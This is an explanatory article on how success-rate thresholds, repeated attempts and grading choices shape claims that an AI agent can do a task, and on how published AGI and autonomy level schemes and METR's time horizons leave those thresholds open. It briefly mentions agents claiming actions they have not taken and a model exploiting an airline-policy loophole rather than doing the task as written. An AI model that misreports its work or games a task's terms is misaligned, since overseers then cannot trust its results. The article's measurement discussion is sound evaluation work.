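# Success-rate thresholds: when an AI system counts as able to do a task

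## What has to be fixed before saying that an AI system can do a task

A success-rate threshold is the share of attempts an AI system must get right to count as able to do a task. Anyone who writes that a model can repair software, book travel or carry out research relies on such a threshold, often without stating it. The choice of threshold matters most for agents, which are language models that repeatedly call tools such as a web browser or a database, read the results and choose the next step. An agent may finish a task on one attempt and fail on another, even when both start from the same point.

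Suppose that a shop tests a customer-support agent on one refund dispute. It runs the agent ten times, each time from a fresh start, and the customer ends up with the correct refund in six of them. A supervisor who checks every refund before the money leaves might say that the agent can settle the dispute, while a manager who wants to leave it running unattended might say, from the same results, that it can't. They agree about how the agent performed but differ on what being able to settle the dispute requires. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin observed in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that researchers were testing models for capabilities without having examined what it means for a model to have one.

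To get from the ten results to a yes or a no, someone has to fix seven things:

- the set of tasks: this one dispute, refund disputes in general, or everything that customers write in about;
- the pass conditions: what must be true at the end for an attempt to count as a success;
- the number of attempts, both how many the testers run and how many the agent gets before its result counts;
- the selector: the person, test suite or other model that picks the good result when there are several;
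- the budget of time, money, computing power and tools for each attempt;
- the people, if any, whose results serve as the comparison;
- the cut-off: the success rate at which the answer turns from no to yes.

### How much each choice can move the result

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, at which the evaluation organisation METR predicts a given success rate. When METR (2026) changed its suite of test tasks and the software that runs them, its time-horizon estimates rose 55% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and fell 35% and 57% for two versions of the older GPT-4, although the models themselves had not changed.

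Pass conditions also cause problems. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates what an agent reports from what it has done. An agent may say it has booked a flight, while the test checks for a reservation in the database. Such a check can still misjudge an agent. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models, also contain errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench because an earlier audit had found faults such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

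Clearer instructions alone can raise an agent's success rate by about ten percentage points. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions for tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work, to spell out what the grader would look for, without adding details that would make the tasks trivial. The success rate of an agent built on GPT-5 rose from 57.6% to 68.1%.

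The computing resources available to an AI system affect its success rate, even when nobody thinks of them as part of the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different resource limits. The success rate was six percentage points higher under the most generous limit than under the strictest. Some of the failures under the strictest limit were crashes unrelated to the model's ability. But once the limit was above about three times the recommended level, the extra memory also let the agent use methods that it could not otherwise run. On one statistics task, some models start by installing large software libraries, and under a tight limit the machine runs out of memory before they write any of the solution.

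Comparing an AI system with humans requires specifying which humans. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of its task lengths are based on the working times of skilled professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average and little context for each task. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and calculated that a systematic error as large as the variation between people would raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3.

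Ten attempts are too few to pin down an agent's success rate. An agent whose true success rate is 80% gets six or fewer right out of ten about one time in eight, and an agent whose true rate is 40% gets six or more right about one time in six, so the shop's result is consistent with either rate. The selector and the cut-off also affect whether the agent counts as able to do the task. If the agent has ten tries and a supervisor who can recognise a correct refund selects from them, it will almost certainly deliver one. A 60% success rate clears a cut-off of 50% but misses one of 80%.

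### Why one model gives different results on one task

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a decoder picks one, often by a random draw. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a different word early on affects every later choice. In a chatbot this may change only the phrasing, but in an agent the text turns into actions. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a refund agent that, given the same customer message, may ask a clarifying question in one run, look up the account first in another, and recommend passing the case to a human in a third. Each action brings back different information, which makes the runs diverge further.

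Testers can turn off random sampling by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the decoder take the top-scoring token every time, but runs can still differ. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Scores from repeats of the whole benchmark under one configuration spread over 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature zero did not narrow the spread. Servers process requests in changing batches and round numbers in slightly different ways, which is enough to change which of two closely scored tokens comes out on top. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Temperature also affected the success rate of one of the models, DeepSWE-preview, which in one setup solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero.

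Other causes lie outside the model. Web pages change, databases update and services time out, whatever the model's settings. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed only the look of the desktop, in ways that made no difference to the task, the share of tasks that a Claude agent solved in all three of its runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. Agents also differ in consistency. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which compared agents on the same 50 tasks, results varied between repeats on 18% of tasks for the most consistent agent and 46% for the least consistent. So the shop's figure of six in ten applies to the model together with its tools, its instructions, its servers and the state of the order database that week. If any of these is replaced, a new count is needed.

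### Pass mark, success rate and share of tasks

"The agent scores 60%" can mean that it earned 60% of the points in a single attempt, that it passed six out of ten attempts, or that it was good enough on 60 out of 100 tasks. Reports of benchmark results often don't specify which.

An attempt scored in points needs a pass mark, the score at which it counts as a success. Anthropic's guide describes two common rules: the combined score must reach a set level, or every check must pass. The choice of rule can change the success rate. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on professional workflows in real business software, reports three attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at handling a staff grievance. One earned nothing, one stalled early, and one earned 19 of 28 points and failed only one stage. The model succeeds in one of the three attempts if the pass mark is 19 points, and in none if every check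 must pass.

Once each attempt is scored as a pass or a fail, the success rate is the share of attempts that pass. It is defined first for a single task, and averaging it over many tasks hides how it varies between them. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu (2026), *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task, which makes up three quarters of the work, and 80% of the time on another, which makes up the rest. Its average success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which is not its rate on either task.

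What many readers want to know is the share of tasks at which the agent reaches some success rate *c*:

share(*c*) = (number of tasks with a success rate of at least *c*) ÷ (number of tasks)

If we weight the two tasks by how often they come up, the agent "can do" all of the work when *c* is 20%, a quarter of it when *c* is 50%, and none when *c* is 90%. The average of 35% doesn't show how this share changes with *c*.

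The distinction also governs how much testing is enough. Suppose that testers draw *M* tasks at random from the kind of work they care about and run each one *N* times. Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of the average success rate is then

(*τ*² + *q*/*N*) ÷ *M*

where *τ*² is the variance of the true success rates from task to task and *q* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the run-to-run variance on a task with success rate *p*. More attempts per task shrink *q*/*N* and leave *τ*² where it was. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, while treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5. A shop that ran its one refund dispute a thousand times would know that dispute very well and would have learned little about refunds.

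### Two readings of "50% success"

An agent that averages 50% over a set of tasks might solve half of them every time and the other half never, or it might solve every task half of the time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that average accuracy does not distinguish predictable failure on certain tasks from random failure at the same rate. If the failures are predictable, a user can learn which tasks to hand over, and retrying a failed one wastes money. If they are random, any task may fail, but another try is well worth it for a user who can recognise a good result.

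METR says its 50% figures fall "somewhere in between" always succeeding on half the tasks and succeeding half the time on every task. For example, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes, near the middle of that range.

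Rabanser and colleagues measure where an agent lies between the two extremes. For each task, they compute (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate, and then average the results over tasks. The value for a task is 1 if the agent always or never succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The last column below shows the average for the two extremes and for METR's thirds.

| Agent | Average success rate | Tasks solved every time | Tasks solved at least sometimes | Outcome consistency |
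|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tasks always, half never | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours | near 50% | about a third | about two thirds | at least 0.67 |
| Every task half of the time | 50% | none | all | 0 |

The agent may not reliably solve every task in the "always" third. METR usually runs each task six times, and an agent with a true success rate of 89% on a task will pass all six runs about half the time. The split into thirds also doesn't carry over to other work. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran a GPT-5 desktop agent ten times on each task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times, which leaves about 42% in the mixed group. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, 24 tasks had at least one pass in five runs, and only 12 of those had five.

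### What a system can produce and what people can leave it to do

The supervisor and the manager in the refund example were making different kinds of claim. The supervisor meant that the agent can produce a correct refund under some conditions, with somebody there to recognise it. The manager was forecasting how the agent would handle future disputes with nobody checking its work.

They call for different evidence. A single verified success can establish that a system is able to produce a result. The research agent in *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark built on real AI research problems, improved on the strongest method it was given in 1 of 15 complete runs. This shows that the agent could make such an improvement, but not reliably. To support the forecast, testers need success rates over many tasks that resemble the ones to come, measured in the setting where the agent will work. One of the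 main researchers behind METR's time-horizon work warns against inferring the forecast from a measured capability, because a 50% time horizon of some number of hours does not mean that people can delegate tasks shorter than that.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes more finely between claims that a capability is completely absent, partially present or robustly present. Fifteen failures in a row don't establish absence, because an agent with a true success rate of 5% will fail that many times in a row almost half the time. Longer runs of failure are also ambiguous, because the fault may lie in the task. When a frontier model scores zero over many attempts, Anthropic's guide advises testers to suspect a problem with the task before a lack of ability in the model.

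## What published AGI and agent levels say about success rates

Researchers and companies often report AI progress in levels, such as "expert", "autonomous" or artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means that a system is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Each of these labels combines a very large number of claims that the system can do a task, so it depends on the same choices as the claim about the refund agent. Most published AGI scales name a human comparison group, but few give a success rate and none limits the number of attempts.

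### Percentiles of skilled adults on "most" tasks

At Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system by its performance on each task and by its generality, the range of tasks on which it performs that well. They define five levels of performance above "No AI":

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human;
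- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults;
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile;
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile;
- Superhuman: better than all humans.

The skilled adults are those who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A percentile is a rank among people, not a success rate, so a system at the 90th percentile on a very hard task may still fail most of the time.

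A system must reach the 50th percentile on "most cognitive tasks" to count as a "Competent AGI". Morris and colleagues "hesitate to specify the number or percentage of tasks" this requires and leave it as an open research question. They give 90% as an example and expect the right figure to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people are generally intelligent even though they don't perform consistently across all tasks.

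Their practical advice can lead to contradictory results. Testers may assume that a system has reached a level if it passes most of a suitable benchmark, including tasks the testers add themselves. To show that it hasn't, they need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A system that passes 95 tasks out of 100 but fails five that people can typically do would therefore count as both reaching the level and not reaching it.

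Morris and colleagues treat reliability as part of performance. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGIs because they could handle so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that writes code or does mathematics but "is not reliably correct" does not yet perform well enough. They do not say what success rate would count as reliable. They also hold that a system should count as an AGI once it has shown that it can perform the required tasks at the required level, whether or not anyone deploys it, but they do not specify how many times it has to show this.

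"Levels of AGI" rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw, even though it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text. The paper adds that in practice DALL-E 2 might be only Competent, since most users could not write prompts that got its best results. The rating does not account for how many pictures a user had to throw away.

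Whether the missing success rate matters can depend on the required share of tasks, which is also missing. Suppose a system matches the median skilled adult on 60 of 100 tasks in every run, on another 30 in about half of its runs, and on the last 10 in none. It passes 60 tasks if testers require every run to be good enough, and 90 if they count the best of many runs. Either count makes it a Competent AGI if "most" means a majority, but only the second does if "most" means 90%.

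### Variation between attempts as measurement error

A later DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. It proposes testing a system on unpublished tasks for each faculty, giving people the same tasks with the same instructions and tools, and calculating the percentage of people the system outperforms.

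This framework compares systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they are skilled at the task. Levels of AGI uses a different comparison group, so the same answers could put a system above the median in this framework and below it in the older one.

Burnell and colleagues set no threshold for AGI, but they describe what different profiles would suggest. A system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties would probably struggle in some real situations, and one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

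They warn that a task can give "wildly different results across repetitions", particularly when it is complex and has many steps. But they list this variation as a source of uncertainty about the score, next to badly written prompts and tasks that fail to isolate the faculty they are meant to test. They want testers to estimate the uncertainty so that nobody mistakes a chance difference between two systems, or between a system and the human sample, for a real one.

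That is sound advice for estimating an average, but it also means that inconsistency never counts against a system. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks would get the same score as one that solves every task half of the time, and extra runs would only make testers more certain of that score. Burnell and colleagues partly address this by insisting that anyone deploying a system also test it in the actual workflow. They also leave speed out of the ten faculties and recommend measuring it separately, because a system that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

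### A score out of 100 that is not a success rate

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its AGI Score is the sum of scores on ten abilities, each worth ten percentage points, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

It would be easy to read the second figure as a success rate of 57%. It is a total of points, and a system earns most of the points by clearing a cut-off on some narrower test. The success rates are in those cut-offs, which differ widely:

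| What the test covers | Test | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long documents | LongBench v2 | above 55% |
| Answering questions about charts | CharXiv | above 80% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | above 85% |
| Logical deduction | LogiQA 2.0 | 86%, the human level |
| Tracking what other people know | FANToM | at least 87.5%, the human level |
| Planning trips and meetings | Natural Plan | at least 90% |
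| School arithmetic in words | GSM8K | above 95% |

A system with a perfect AGI Score might still get more than four in ten LongBench questions wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues justify a few of the cut-offs by human performance, but the others are round numbers with no stated reason. For WinoGrande, they ask for a system that is "reliably solving" such puzzles and treat accuracy above 85% as strong evidence of this, so "reliably" here allows about one error in seven.

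None of these cut-offs is meant to be final. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good result on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they invite graders to use the best tests available at the time and publish their own estimates. They forbid outside tools in some tests, and in the speed tests they count a model's "thinking" time against the limit. They do not state how many attempts a model gets at a question, or whether graders should average the attempts or take the best one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, found that their definition also leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

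Adding up the points causes a separate problem. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a simple average lets excellence in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this, noting that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile. The objection has no force at a score of 100%, which requires full marks in every ability, but it applies to all the scores reported so far, which people use to judge how close AGI is.

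### Levels that assign roles

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the familiar levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, by who does what. At the lower levels, a person drives with some assistance. At Level 3, the system drives but a person must take over when alerted, and at Level 5, the system drives everywhere with no human driver. The levels include no failure rate, so a car that needs rescuing every day and one that needs it once a year can both be Level 4.

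Morris and colleagues cite the SAE levels as their model, because a shared scale made it easier to discuss policy and progress. Their second scale, which describes autonomy, resembles the SAE levels most closely. It runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. They estimate which performance level makes each role possible or likely. Full autonomy, for example, becomes likely with an Exceptional AGI. They give no success rate for any role, although they assume that a system in the highest role knows when to consult a human. They also stress that designers may choose less autonomy than a system's abilities would allow, so a system's role is not evidence of how often it succeeds.

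OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". It doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform, at what cost, or whether "outperform" refers to the average result, the best result or the rate of serious mistakes. Morris and colleagues treat the definition as demanding and place it near their Exceptional level, but a reader who took "humans" to mean the average worker would place it lower.

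OpenAI's five stages, which became public in 2024, are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. They describe kinds of work, such as human-level problem-solving at the second stage and the work of a whole organisation at the fifth, but do not specify how often a system must succeed.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that the term "agent" still has no standard definition. They quote OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Whether the refund agent fits that description depends on how the reader interprets "accomplish". Lassiter and Bent also cite earlier work that criticizes agent evaluations for not accounting for differences in cost, so two agents at the same stage may have had very different budgets.

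### The assisted evaluation and its threshold *T*

A role-based scale can still include a success rate if testers ask how much help an agent needs in order to reach it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a procedure of this kind. Their five levels describe the user's part in the work:

- Level 1, operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request;
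- Level 2, collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the tasks;
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences;
- Level 4, approver: the user only resolves blockages and signs off on important actions;
- Level 5, observer: the user can watch the agent or switch it off, and nothing else.

Feng and colleagues regard the level as a design decision, because a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action. An ordinary benchmark therefore can't reveal it. Their "assisted evaluation" puts a user on standby, who may be a person or another AI agent, and looks for the least involvement with which the agent reaches a threshold *T*:

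1. The agent attempts the benchmark tasks without any help. If it achieves at least *T* on all the main tasks, it counts as Level 5.
2. If it falls short, the testers run it again, and the user now gives the kind of help that belongs to Level 4, such as approving or rejecting an action. If it falls short again, the next round adds the advice that belongs to Level 3. The user does more in each round until the agent reaches *T*.
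3. The user keeps a log of all this help, and the testers use the log to decide which level the agent was at when it reached *T*.

Placing an agent at Level 1 takes five rounds. To save money, testers can start at the level they expect and then increase or decrease the amount of help.

Feng and colleagues call *T* a threshold for accuracy or completion but give it no value, even though the value can decide an agent's level. For example, an agent that succeeds in 70% of attempts alone, 85% with approvals and 96% with advice is at Level 5 if *T* is 60%, Level 4 if *T* is 80% and Level 3 if *T* is 95%.

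They also don't specify how many runs each round should have. If testers use one task and run it once per round, they can mistake chance for autonomy. An agent with a 50% success rate that gets no benefit from help would reach Level 5 half the time, Level 4 a quarter of the time and a lower level otherwise. In the last two cases, someone reading the log would think the user's help made the difference, when the agent had simply had another try.

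The choice of *T* would matter a good deal if, as Feng and colleagues suggest, an independent body issued certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. With *T* at 95%, the agent above would get a certificate for Level 3, even though it finishes 70% of its tasks without help. That threshold would be a cautious choice for a customer who wants dependable work, but it would mislead a regulator who wants to know what the agent might do unattended.

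### A scale with numbers

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) criticises existing scales as descriptive and sets out to give each level numerical thresholds. The scale runs from AAI-0, automation that follows a fixed script, to AAI-4, "Full AGI", with a further level for superintelligence. To qualify for a level, a system must reach minimum scores between 0 and 1 on axes such as autonomy, planning and tool use. AAI-0 requires an autonomy score of 0.95 on scripted workflows, and AAI-1, the level of early agents built on language models, requires 0.5 on bounded tasks.

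These look like success rates of 95% and 50%, but they measure something else. The raw autonomy score is the average over all tasks of

min(*a* ÷ *H*, 1)

where *a* is the number of actions that the system takes without interruption and *H* is a cap that the testers choose. They then rescale the result so that 0 stands for a strong existing system and 1 for a target such as the performance of an expert team. Success does not enter the formula. An agent that carries out all *H* steps undisturbed and refunds the wrong customer gets full marks.

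Only the AAI-1 gate sets a plain success rate. An agent must use at least three tools with at least 60% success after testers have made mild changes to the environment. Higher levels use a combined tool score, which is the cube root of the product of three factors: the share of the necessary tools that the agent uses, its success rate after such changes, and a bonus for the number of kinds of tool. AAI-4 requires a tool score of 0.8. If an agent has full marks on the other two factors and the rescaling leaves the score unchanged, it needs a success rate of only 0.8³, or about 51%.

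Chojecki calls the thresholds "defaults", which each field may tighten over time, and does not derive them from human success rates or from the harm failures cause. The values look reasonable, but only one, at the superintelligence level, has a statistical basis. It requires the system to beat human experts by about two standard errors, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence.

Chojecki is more careful about test conditions, averaging results over repeated random draws instead of taking the best run, and requiring testers to account for fees, computing time and human minutes the same way throughout a comparison. The overall index is a geometric mean, so it is zero if any axis is zero, which avoids the objection to the AGI Score.

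### Is it reasonable to leave the number open?

There are good reasons to be wary of using one success rate for every task. An editor can use a program that suggests headlines even if half of them are bad, but a shop would soon be in trouble if a program paid half of its refunds wrongly. A scale for all cognitive work has to cover both kinds of task and remain useful as tests change. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, so passing 90% of this year's tasks would not mean the same as passing 90% of next year's. They also think that people from many organisations and disciplines should help design the benchmark.

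But differences between fields justify setting several numbers rather than omitting them. Hendrycks and colleagues already use cut-offs from 55% to 95% within one definition. Chojecki lets testers set a separate pass mark for each task. Feng and colleagues could keep *T* open and require every certificate to state the value testers used.

The argument that levels must last is weaker. METR kept reporting 50% time horizons after it changed its test tasks, so a success rate can stay fixed while the tasks change.

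If a scale leaves the success rate open, whoever applies it also has to pick one. A company announcing a new model can count the best of many runs, a critic can insist on success in every run, and both can claim to follow the published definition. It is still true, in defence of leaving the rate open, that no single rate suits all tasks and that, as Chojecki's gates show, a number without a reason behind it settles little. But people can still state a rate whenever they claim a level. "Competent on 90% of the tasks, with at least 80% success on each in single attempts" is clumsier than "Competent", but other testers could check it.

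The table compares the schemes on the choices that such a claim would have to state.

| Scheme | Stated success rate | Attempts allowed | Budget | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | none; a percentile on "most" tasks | not stated | not stated | adults with the relevant skill; unskilled people at the lowest level |
| Autonomy levels (Morris and colleagues) | none | not stated | not stated | none |
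| Cognitive profiles (Burnell and colleagues) | none; a percentile for each faculty | not stated; variation counts as uncertainty | same tools as the human sample; speed measured separately | representative adults with upper secondary education |
| AGI Score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | differs by test, from above 55% to above 95% | not stated | time limits and a ban on tools in some tests | a well-educated adult |
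| User roles (Feng and colleagues) | *T*, without a value | not stated | not stated | none; the user assists |
| OpenAI's Charter | none | not stated | not stated | "humans" |
| OpenAI's five stages | none | not stated | not stated | human-level problem-solving at the second stage |
| Kardashev-style scale (Chojecki) | 60% for tool use at AAI-1; otherwise combined scores | average over repeated runs, number not fixed | same cost accounting for all systems, amount not fixed | expert teams and professionals |
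| SAE driving levels | none | not stated | not stated | none; the driver has a role |

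## Fifty, eighty or ninety-nine percent: what the cut-off changes

Most published levels don't specify a required success rate, so readers can't tell from them how much less a system can do when that rate rises. METR's time horizons allow this comparison because METR calculates two for each model from the same runs, one for 50% success and one for 80%. In February 2026, it put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes, nearly two working days of a skilled person's labour, and the 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes.

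### The curve behind the horizons

METR's current suite contains about 230 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a skilled person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR scores each attempt at a task as a pass or a fail and then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from 100% to 0% as tasks get longer:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

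Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task. METR estimates *h* and *β* separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The success rate is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The steepness *β* describes how fast success falls off around that point. If *β* is large, a model goes from almost always passing to almost always failing within a narrow range of task lengths, while a small *β* stretches the decline from minutes to days.

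Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon at rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the steepness of the curve has no effect. At 80% it is 1/4 and at 99% it is 1/99, so a system with a flat curve reaches these success rates only on much shorter tasks.

### From fourteen hours to nine seconds

The February figures for Opus 4.6 are enough to work out its curve. Its 50% horizon of 14.5 hours was 13.8 times its 80% horizon, so 4^(1/*β*) = 13.8, which makes 1/*β* about 1.89 and *β* about 0.53. The same curve gives a horizon of 14 minutes at 90% success and a little over three minutes at 95%. At 99%, the horizon is 14.5 hours divided by 99^1.89, or about nine seconds.

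The nine-second figure is unreliable. METR did not publish such a figure, and it depends on two other estimates and the assumption that the curve keeps its shape up to 99%. A small change to either estimate changes the result a lot. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected its fitting procedure, which had mistakenly penalised large values of *β* and so made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to 11 hours 59 minutes and raised its 80% horizon to about 1 hour 10 minutes. With these values, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 19 seconds, about twice the earlier figure, although the model had not attempted any new tasks.

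The curve's logistic shape is also doubtful. It makes success on very short tasks almost certain, but real models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. If a model passes 90% of a group of tasks for which the curve predicts 99.9%, the mismatch affects the fit so strongly that the entire curve flattens, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR tested the size of this effect by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this record was strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

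Errors in the human times distort the curve in the same direction. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For tasks where it relied on a researcher's guess instead, the factor is four. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. A statistical adjustment for these errors gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, though METR warns against taking the adjusted numbers too seriously.

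The table lists these variants and one in which all models share the same steepness. The last column shows the formula's result for each pair.

| Treatment of the Opus 4.6 results | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 estimate | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 9 seconds |
| March 2026 correction | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 19 seconds |
| Correction, adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | just over 1 minute |
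| Same steepness for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | 2 minutes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h | just over 2 h | about 4 minutes |

The 50% and 80% horizons each vary by a factor of about two, and the 99% horizon by a factor of more than 20.

Human time may also not be a steady enough measure of difficulty for this kind of extrapolation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a flexible curve and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Any extrapolation from an hour down to a few seconds includes this range where difficulty hardly changes.

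The 50% figure is still imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central estimate literally. When METR left out the small public part of its task suite, the 50% horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few optimisation tasks at which the model was unusually good.

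### The newest figures

By May 2026, METR's suite was running out of sufficiently hard tasks, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

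A 50% horizon of 27 hours is compatible with very different 80% horizons. The 80% horizon would be a little over two and a half hours if the curve were as flat as the corrected one for Opus 4.6, but almost nine hours if the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work.

### A constant risk of failure

That second possibility comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, started from the idea that a task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. If longer tasks simply have more steps and each is equally risky, success decays exponentially, as a radioactive substance does:

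success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks completes a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. If the half-life is *h*, the horizon at any other success rate *p* is *h* × log₂(1/*p*), or about a third of the half-life at 80% and a seventieth at 99%. For Opus 4.6, the corrected 50% horizon of 12 hours would mean a horizon of 3 hours 50 minutes at 80% and 10 minutes at 99%.

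METR's data never fitted Ord's model very well, though the model has the appeal of needing only one number to give the horizon at every success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced time horizons, reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, while Ord's model predicts about three times. For Opus 4.6 the corrected factor is about ten. Later analyses therefore let the risk of failure change during a task and concluded that it falls as the task goes on. Ord accepted this in 2026, writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" (quoted in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao, 2026).

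Zhao argues that this retraction goes too far, because the same curve can arise when the risk is constant within every task but differs between tasks. If an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half, its overall success rate is 80% at about 40 minutes and 50% at about 3 hours. The ratio between those times, 4.5, is within the range that Kwa and colleagues measured, even though the risk never changes during any task. The risk appears to fall because the agent's successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier kind. More generally, Zhao proves that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a logistic curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

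Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information, because they should mostly agree with one another if differences between tasks explain the curve. Zhao cites an independent analysis of METR's repeated runs that found a *rising* risk of failure after allowing for such differences. That conclusion still assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao found a case where a similar assumption fails. In four experiments with two openly available models, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the steps that the short and long versions shared. Much of the drop came from the longer lists the models had to read. These tasks were artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to software work, but the results are a reason not to treat a long task as a series of short ones with known odds of success.

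### Why METR uses 50%, and whether 80% keeps pace

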